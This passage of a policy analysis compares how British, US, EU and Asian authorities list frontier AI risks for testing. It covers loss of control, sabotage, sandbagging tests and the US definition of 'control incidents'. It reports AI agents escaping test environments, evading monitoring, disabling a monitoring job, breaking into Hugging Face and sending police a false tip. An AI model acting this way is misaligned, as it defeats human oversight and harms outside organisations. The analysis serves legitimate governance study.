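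It breaks each of those abilities into smaller ones and builds a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks. This produced 50 tasks for self-replication. In one task, a model must copy a model's weights outside the system while completing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. The institute can then see which parts of a dangerous ability are improving, even while models still fail at the whole.

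The team planned three kinds of test for sandbagging, which means behaving differently when tested. The tests would check whether a model misbehaves too rarely for a small number of runs to catch, waits to misbehave until the date suggests that pre-release testing is over, or recognises a test and underperforms on purpose.

The institute's tests for criminal misuse were much simpler. Working with other parts of government, it wrote requests for help with crime, such as asking how to embezzle money from an employer without the auditors noticing. It reworded them to make a larger set, put them to various models and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. These early tests used only text and one request at a time. They showed whether a model would comply, but not whether its answer would help a criminal more than an internet search would. The institute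 planned studies with human participants to find that out.

### What the security agencies contribute

The National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research help the institute identify cyberattacks that could do serious harm. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, works with it on dual-use science. The Home Office, police and national security bodies help describe how criminals might use AI. The institute then builds tests for the abilities those scenarios require.

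This arrangement makes it easier for misuse to get on the list and stay there, because an agency that already deals with hackers or fraud can supply information about them and use the results immediately. For autonomous systems, the agenda refers instead to regular discussions with frontier developers and other researchers, and it names no agency already responsible for dealing with misaligned models.

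That has begun to change since the incidents of summer 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are now working on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government expects that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it usually prepares for.

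People outside government cannot tell how often an agency's advice has decided what the institute tests. The institute keeps some of its methods and objectives secret, and its agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science. According to the agenda, though, the list of risks may change in response to advice from government, society and the national security community.

### The list since December 2025

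In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI listed loss of control separately from autonomy skills for the first time. It gave no reason, and the two categories overlap, since self-replication appears under both. Societal impacts returned as a category, but the examples were now AI's influence on people and its use in critical sectors. Criminal misuse was not among the domains, but the report presented only a selection of the institute's research, so that work may have continued.

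The institute does not appear to have published a new research agenda in 2026. Its website still lists alignment and control among its research areas, along with cyber misuse and safeguards (AI Security Institute). In May it began working with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience, and published a study of how people's ability to oversee AI systems could decline (AI Security Institute).

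Ministers have also become more explicit about loss of control. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced the government would consider stronger protection for hospitals, utilities and other essential services against "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". But when AI minister Kanishka Narayan welcomed the institute's extra £120 million later that month, the threats he mentioned were cyberattacks and biological risks, The Straits Times reported. Loss of control has a secure place in the institute's research, but ministers still seem to find misuse easier to explain when they spend money.

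### Would an Act of Parliament settle the list?

The government once drafted a bill on frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that the bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned the UK's institute into an arm's-length body, giving it more independence from ministers. By April 2026 the government's position was that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while the UK's institute built up evidence about the risks. According to Hansard, Narayan gave this answer when asked about safety assessments before companies develop dangerous systems.

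Regulating AI at the point of use works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, because employers and hospitals already have regulators. It works poorly against sabotage inside an AI company, where a model could corrupt research or disable monitoring before any customer has used it.

Pressure for a law grew during the year. In a Lords debate in June, one speaker called for AI principles to be put into law and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

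The government's October proposals were narrower. The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already under way, to improve protection against AI risks, and would examine how organisations could report near misses. The proposals would not give the institute a statutory list of risks or a right to test models.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The first of the ten gaps it identified was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training or block a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of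 Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee would have ministers decide which risks society should accept, the institute supply technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the rules.

Under that plan, ministers would still mostly decide which risks the law covers, but they would have to state their choices and defend them to Parliament. At present MPs can struggle even to question the institute. In September the same committee, under its earlier name, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then proposed fell during a parliamentary recess, when members were unavailable (Business and Trade Committee (2026)).

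## How have the US executive branch's lists changed since 2023?

The British institute kept loss of control on its list when ministers renamed the institute. In the United States, President Biden's officials put a model's evasion of human control on a federal list in 2023. President Trump's officials left it off the list they wrote for the Commerce Department's testing center in 2025. In October 2026, three agencies included it in joint guidance as a kind of incident that companies should prepare for, but the center's own published list still doesn't mention it.

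The last column of the table shows whether a document mentions control or autonomy at all, even if it doesn't tell an agency to test for either.

| Date | Document | Risks named | Control or autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Yes |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, automated AI development | Yes |
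| June 2025 | Statement creating CAISI | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, backdoors in adversaries' systems | No |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons and explosives, security flaws | As a research subject |
| June to August 2026 | Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | Advanced hacking ability | Not in the tests |
| September 2026 | White House Accord with AI companies | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unauthorised access | Alignment, for companies to monitor |
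| October 2026 | Guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Uninstructed actions by AI agents | Yes, as an incident |
| November 2026 | The center's own web page | Same as June 2025 | No |

### The Biden administration's two lists

Executive Order 14110 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that was very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

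The deception example concerns the model's own conduct, but the definition is about capability, so a model could meet it without ever having deceived anyone.

The order's list was mainly for developers. Companies that trained such models had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected them and what their red-team tests (deliberate attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws) had found. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, companies had to report any results they already had on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, but they did not have to test for these.

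A year later, in the National Security Memorandum, Biden told government agencies which tests to run themselves. The AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's center was then called, was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified cyber tests, and the Department of Energy would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute would plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

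Other agencies therefore had a role in the cyber, chemical and biological testing, but the memorandum gave none of them a matching task for autonomous behaviour or automated AI development. As in Britain, no existing agency dealt with misaligned models.

The phrase about autonomous malicious behaviour is also ambiguous. It could describe a model that runs a whole cyberattack after a criminal gives it one instruction, which is misuse, or a model that attacks something nobody told it to attack. An evaluator could satisfy the memorandum by testing only for the first. The joint test that the American and British institutes published the following month did not cover sabotage.

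### "Demonstrable risks"

Trump repealed Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. That June, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

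The center's work changed less than Lutnick's language suggests. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called its main role "more or less the same", since it would still test models, help write voluntary standards and deal with companies on the government's behalf. The center's focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons came from Lutnick's statement, as did its search for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

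This list omitted nuclear weapons and autonomous behaviour. The nuclear omission is easy to explain, because CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and most of the relevant knowledge is classified. That doesn't explain the omission of autonomy, for which Lutnick gave no reason. His officials may have thought the danger too speculative to call demonstrable, or regarded the three named risks as examples and left the rest to the center's judgement.

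The White House's AI Action Plan, published a month later, recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with help from CAISI, on AI control, interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and resistance to attack. The main reason it gave was that people cannot fully predict what advanced models will do, which makes it hard to rely on them in defence and other work where lives are at stake. For CAISI's evaluations of frontier models, the plan named cyber risks and CBRN weapons and explosives, but it did not name control.

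The plan also called for NIST to help bring AI into existing incident response practice. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's concern that "if systems fail", the damage to critical services should be small and help should come quickly. That passage of the plan became the official basis for the guidance on control incidents, although a reader would probably think of a hospital system crashing rather than an agent deceiving its overseers.

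The list from June 2025 was still in use in late November 2026. NIST's web page for the center had the same sentence about demonstrable risks, except that "SI", for "super intelligence", had replaced "AI". NIST had not changed the list after that summer's incidents, in which agents broke into real organisations.

CAISI's work has gone somewhat beyond its list, as its research on cheating by agents shows. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions is a sensible way to find out what a model can do for an attacker, but it is less useful for finding out what the model does unprompted in normal use, because removing safeguards can change its behaviour.

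### Security officials take over in 2026

In April 2026 the administration learned from Anthropic's Mythos Preview how good models had become at hacking, and officials began to argue over who should test them. That month the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and then took the announcement down.

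On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the NSA's director responsible for judging models' hacking abilities in classified tests. The following week officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter said White House officials had also ordered the May announcement removed. A national-security memorandum published that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

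The halt seems to have been incomplete. The center's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. The center has also issued guidance since then. But in November ABC News still described it as having stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released its safety assessments. The exceptions would fit a rule that the center may write about foreign models and general methods but not about how American models perform, though no official has announced such a rule.

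The silence matters a lot for misalignment because outsiders can no longer tell from the center's reports whether it tested American models for sabotage and found something, or never tested them.

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking ability by the deadline in the June order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this came only weeks after agents had broken into real companies. The framework would measure the skill that let those agents break in, but not their willingness to do so without permission. A skilled model that hacks only when asked could therefore get the same score as one that attacks strangers to complete an assigned task.

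### A new name, an accord and a letter

The order that turned CAISI into CAISSI, which Trump signed on 29 September, has not changed the scope of the center's work. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, though it also calls for officials to propose a new statutory definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, but under the order's definition, an "SI agent" in American official documents may be an ordinary program that books flights.

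The same day, Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of frontier models during training and use, commission outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to read the results. The accord lists cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as unauthorised access to technical systems, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). This makes alignment an official concern again but leaves the monitoring to companies. The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

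Two senators then asked the government to do more of the testing itself. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote on 13 October to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They said that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. That number is much larger than the few dozen cases companies have described publicly, perhaps because it includes minor events that nobody has yet investigated.

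Most of the senators' evidence was about control, but their request was more general. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to be able to test models for "serious national security risks". They also asked that CAISSI get enough money and expertise to keep up with the companies. An official could therefore keep testing only for weapons and hacking and still claim to have followed their advice.

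### What counts as a control incident

Three days after the letter, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives the federal government's clearest description of misaligned behaviour so far. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

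The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use.

The definition doesn't require that anyone be harmed or that anyone outside the company be affected. Investigators can apply it without showing that the agent had a secret goal or meant to deceive anyone, so it covers much more than scheming. The billing agent that turned off its monitoring job would probably qualify even if nobody had written a rule against doing that, because the restriction can be implicit.

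The weak point is the word "significant", because the agencies do not set a threshold for it. They also leave a standard way of scoring severity to future work. As a result, one company could record an incident while another with the same experience recorded nothing.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an engineer might discover that a supposedly sealed test environment has had an open internet connection for a week, but that no agent used it. If an agent had used the connection to attack a company and failed to get in, the event would probably count as a full incident, because the agent would already have gone beyond its task.

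### Why "uninstructed" matters

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying commands an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or if the action came from a backdoor someone deliberately planted in the model. NIST had named hijacking and backdoors among the dangers in January, when it asked companies how to secure agents, according to *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026).

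The agencies make almost the same distinction as the one between the two meanings of "sabotage", so the billing case would not be a control incident in the version where a disgruntled employee gave the order.

This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. In AISI's simulation, an automatic reply told GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement. The better reading is that this wasn't an instruction, since nobody directed the model to attack anything, but a company that wanted to keep its incident count low might call it one. Backdoors are hard to classify for a different reason, because investigators may take months to discover that anyone planted them.

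The definition also excludes most capability tests, because a model that disables its monitor on a researcher's orders is following instructions. But a tester could use the definition almost unchanged to decide which runs to count in a propensity test.

### How it differs from a cybersecurity incident

The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that endanger information or a computer system without lawful authority. It also covers violations of law or security policy and imminent threats of such violations. The agencies explain in a footnote that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The same event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was.

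Here is how the two definitions would probably apply to some invented cases.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals a model's weights | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak private files | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's network to finish its task | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |
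| Staff find and close an escape route before any agent uses it | No, a near miss | Only if it broke a security policy or put a system in imminent danger |

The agencies' examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain include agents that make payments, move physical machinery or contact outsiders without permission. A security team that only looks for intruders could miss all three, because the agent may be using accounts and equipment it was allowed to use.

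### What companies should do about one

Much of the advice to companies is ordinary security practice, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, restricting its internet connections, telling it clearly what is out of bounds, and having a quick way to stop it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the guidance the government's most detailed on securing the environments in which companies test models.

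Other parts make sense only if the system under investigation might mislead the people investigating it. According to the National Law Review, companies should make sure agents cannot interfere with logs, and should assume a model's output might contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and any AI that helps them should come from a different model family. They should also check whether similar agents took part.

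The most specialised advice concerns incidents during training. A developer that penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to avoid getting caught rather than to stop cheating, which is a standard worry in alignment research. The agencies that wrote the document, including the NSA, want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

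The agencies also recommend outside auditors and warn against relying only on AI to restrain AI. Following that warning would be a big change for some developers. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models being tested, because there was too much data for people to read.

Companies should meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and any computers it broke into. If companies report honestly, the government will learn much more about misalignment than it could from breach reports.

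An executive at the security company Mitiga made the sharpest criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the likely total above 80. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the company involved, but the practices are written for developers and give little help to a business defending itself against an agent. He also objects that the definition excludes prompt injections and backdoors, although an agent acting on either can do just as much damage.

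His firm sells security services, so it has an interest in broader rules. He also somewhat overstates the neglect of victims, since the agencies do tell developers to notify affected parties, including those that weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. He is right that developers can do this only if they notice the incident. In one case he cites, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

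Excluding prompt injections is easier to defend. They are attacks by people, and if the government counted them together with actions that no one had directed, a rise in the total could mean either more criminals or worse-behaved models, which require different responses.

### Does defining an incident put the risk on an evaluation list?

The guidance covers how companies should prepare for uninstructed actions and what they should do afterwards, but it does not direct CAISI to test any model for them. CAISI helped write the guidance, but a month later its own page still listed only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it would focus on.

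Still, because of the definition, officials can no longer justify leaving control off the list by saying that nobody in government knows what the risk means or how to recognise it. The agencies also ask companies to assess risks before training or testing an agent, and to bring in independent evaluators, who will need to know what to evaluate. If incident reports reach CAISSI, its staff will have real cases on which to base tests, and it will be harder to call the risk undemonstrated.

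The definition may also have effects outside government. A National Law Review article predicts that it will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and that courts and others will judge companies' conduct against the practices even though they are voluntary.

NIST seems to regard the guidance as part of longer-term work on incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented it as progress on the 2025 Action Plan and had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the Hugging Face breach. The project therefore predates the breach, though the summer's events gave the agencies much better examples. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering splitting its main incident-response handbook in two, with one part covering cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other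 covering misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That would give misalignment a settled place in federal incident response, though still not in federal testing.

### Commerce, the security agencies or the White House

The three possible homes for this work would probably lead to different lists, because each employs different people and answers to different pressures.

Under the Commerce Department, testing is civilian and mostly unclassified, and CAISI can publish its findings when the White House allows it. OpenAI lobbied for the center to keep its powers and called for it to get more money and responsibilities. Some of the center's staff, such as Paul Christiano, know how to look for misaligned behaviour. The center is also the part of government best placed to publish tests that other researchers can check and improve, which new areas of testing like sabotage need most. But Commerce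 exists to promote economic growth, and some members of Congress worry that this could conflict with safety. The center also depends on companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass them.

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have pushed for security to count for more in evaluations. Their case is strong for hacking and weapons, where the best experts have clearances and publishing a detailed result could help an attacker. This approach favours tests of cyber capability, such as those the June order created. The NSA's part in the October guidance suggests that its officials take uninstructed behaviour seriously, at least when it looks like an intrusion. They have less reason to care about a model that quietly gives its developer bad research advice. If security agencies tested for that, other scientists might never see the results.

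Lawmakers have also discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, and some want to write its duties into law. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts, so the center would probably do more work on weapons of mass destruction there.

The White House can act faster than any agency and can make other departments listen. Commerce formally made the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle between people close to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks. Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing by any agency could delay models and slow innovation. A list that depends on such struggles can change in a week. It will tend to follow the latest alarm, which in 2026 was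 hacking, and a risk that hasn't made headlines may have nobody to argue for it.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is filling in. Supporters of closer ties to the president think they could bring the center more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

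In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, with 120 days to make recommendations. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says its remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. The work on standards or breaches could cover control, but only if Clayton's staff choose to include it.

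If a developer's model were subtly corrupting the research meant to make its successor safe, the NSA would find no intrusion, the Department of Energy would find no weapon, and the White House would probably not hear about it until something else went wrong. CAISI has staff who could design a test for this kind of sabotage, but they would need the developer's permission to run it, and nobody has yet told them to seek that permission.

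## Which risks do the European Union and Asian governments list?

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must assess the risks of loss of control, CBRN attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation before it puts an advanced model on the market. By contrast, nobody has told the American center to test for sabotage. The independent experts who wrote the Code started with six risks and ended with four. Some critics attacked them for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list, and others for keeping loss of control on it. In Asia, China's main framework names loss of control, while Japan's evaluation guide has no heading for it.

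### Recital 110

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk but does not give an exhaustive list of such risks. Its fullest set of examples is in Recital 110. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose but create no duties of their own. *Recital 110*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, starts with broad effects such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

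The recital then covers risks that "international approaches" had already identified, repeating word for word the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase was a compromise between diplomats, and it entered EU law a little over eight months after the summit.

Recital 110 also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, damage to privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. The legislators did not rank these risks, so the people who drafted the Code had to decide which ones every signatory would assess.

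### Six risks become four

The Commission appointed independent chairs to write the Code, and they published three drafts before the final text. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
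|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | A possible source of risk |
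| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal | Optional | An example to consider |

The six risks in the first column come from DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code* explains that the drafters listed automated AI research because it could greatly speed up AI development and make it unpredictable.

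A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved this risk into "loss of human oversight", together with models that evade oversight or tend to deceive. It kept discrimination as a risk but limited it to large-scale illegal discrimination, for example through widespread use of a model in important automated decisions.

The drafters also explained some practical considerations behind their choice of risks. A risk should be sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks, developers should be able to assess it, and existing work should have shown that at least part of it can be assessed. These considerations favour risks that people already study. The drafters kept a reference to international approaches in the final text but dropped the other two considerations, so a risk no longer needs an established test to meet the published criteria.

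The European Commission's final text still includes the capability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, and says loss of control may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving" other AI. But automated research could also be dangerous while people remain in control. If AI helped a company's staff develop new models ten times as fast, they might have too little time to test each one. The first draft listed that danger separately. Under the final text, a company would have to connect it to one of the four specified risks or identify it as an additional systemic risk.

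### The dispute over discrimination

In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list, which already included privacy. They acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but thought they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection and digital platform laws.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected within days. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly by requiring a risk to result directly from a model's most advanced capabilities. CDT thinks they should also have considered how widely an advanced model can spread an old kind of harm. But the Act's definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the drafters had some basis for their reading.

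CDT's better argument is that discrimination can pass even the narrow test. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who used it. One study of dialect can't show that every kind of discrimination grows with model size, but it casts doubt on a general rule that leaves discrimination out.

The other laws also have gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers". Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models inside them. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may therefore have to deal with bias that it cannot remove by redesigning its own product.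 CDT adds that the draft Code did not require the model's developer to disclose its bias detection measures to such a company.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, also warned that the draft was moving away from the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

The drafters did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. The final text requires companies to draw on examples that include non-discrimination and privacy when they search for further risks, but companies can then decide that neither is a systemic risk of their model.

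### The dispute over loss of control

Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, thought the compulsory list was still too long. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable but proposed moving the other three risks to the optional list, at least until a review it expected in two years. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models, and complained that developers could decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" manipulation.

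Hugging Face called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It said that much of the supporting research came from companies that benefit if people think their models are powerful, and that outsiders could not inspect the systems those companies had tested. It also argued that large developers could afford to produce results with some connection to these risks, whereas small, open developers depend on methods that other scientists accept and cannot prove they have been careful enough if no such method exists.

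Hugging Face's concern about unsettled methods remains a fair criticism of any compulsory test. The company has an interest in lighter rules for open developers, because they use its platform, but the same concern led OpenAI to keep several autonomy risks in its research categories.

The claim about science fiction has held up less well. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on their internet access and communication, and broke into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, so it had not permanently lost control. But the breach showed that agents can evade important limits without being told to, and that a developer can take weeks to respond properly. The case for studying the risk no longer depends mainly on demonstrations by companies with products to sell.

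### How the final Code defines loss of control

The European Commission's final text defines the risk of loss of control as coming from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" matters because a company might be able to shut a model down on most days but not when the model has disabled an alarm. The definition does not require the loss to be permanent, whereas the International AI Safety Report reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

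Misalignment is one of several things that may lead to loss of control, along with deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking and a model's ability to reason about itself. A company therefore has to consider misalignment when it assesses loss of control, but misalignment that leads only to badly written reports, for example, would not be a specified risk.

This arrangement lets assessors look for several routes to the same disaster without first agreeing on whether a model really has goals. But it may also lead a company to concentrate on dramatic cases, such as a model that nobody can shut down, and pay too little attention to a model that quietly makes its overseers less effective.

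### Sabotage as an insider threat

The Code mentions sabotage in its security rules but not in its list of systemic risks. Signatories must guard against insider threats, including "sabotage carried out by models" and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The European Commission's wording clearly covers the newer sense of sabotage.

The specific safeguards are much narrower than that wording suggests. A company should run a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems, to stop it copying itself elsewhere. The company should also check its training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage to the model's training and use. That check might find examples a model had planted to influence its successor, but it would not catch a model that gives researchers subtly bad advice or, like the billing agent,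 turns off a monitoring job. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

A company can also skip the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes more sense for theft than for sabotage. A thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one, but a mediocre model with access to a company's monitoring system can still damage that system. The company would still have to assess loss of control, so the exemption doesn't remove sabotage from the Code entirely.

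The testing rules require evaluators to use methods that minimise the chance of a model deceiving them, including by sandbagging. The drafters did not specify a method that works, and AISI's experience suggests that finding one will be hard, because models can often tell its tests from real use.

### What a signatory must do about a specified risk

A company must assess all four risks, even if it considers one irrelevant to its model. For each risk, it must write scenarios for how harm could occur, gather outside evidence, test the model, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be. If it then decides the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead. CSET notes that this continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

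For each specified risk, the company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For a risk that the company identifies itself, it can use other criteria if tiers would not be suitable. This is one of the main practical differences between risks on the compulsory list and risks given as examples, because the AI Office can compare a company's results with definite tiers.

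The drafters required companies to define tiers by capability and let them add propensities. This rule suits CBRN risks better than loss of control. Two models might, for example, both be able to disable a monitor undetected in 60 per cent of attempts when a tester tells them to. If only one of them also does so unprompted, in one ordinary task in 1,000, that model would be much more dangerous to deploy, but a company that measured only capability would place both in the same tier. A careful assessor should still notice the difference when estimating the probability of harm.

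Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one they have already assessed, or they cannot find any after a proper search. The evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters consider 20 business days appropriate for most tests. To rule out a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs in which it never appears, so whether 20 days is enough depends on how long each run takes.

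The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model reaches the market. The report must justify the decision to proceed and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more samples. The report must also describe how people use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, since these are the settings where a model could sabotage safety research. Companies generally must update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

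When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends mainly on the outcome:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's copying of its own weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

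The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day rule. The billing agent's week without monitoring would not require a report, although it might later appear in one as part of a pattern of near misses.

### What companies that do not sign face

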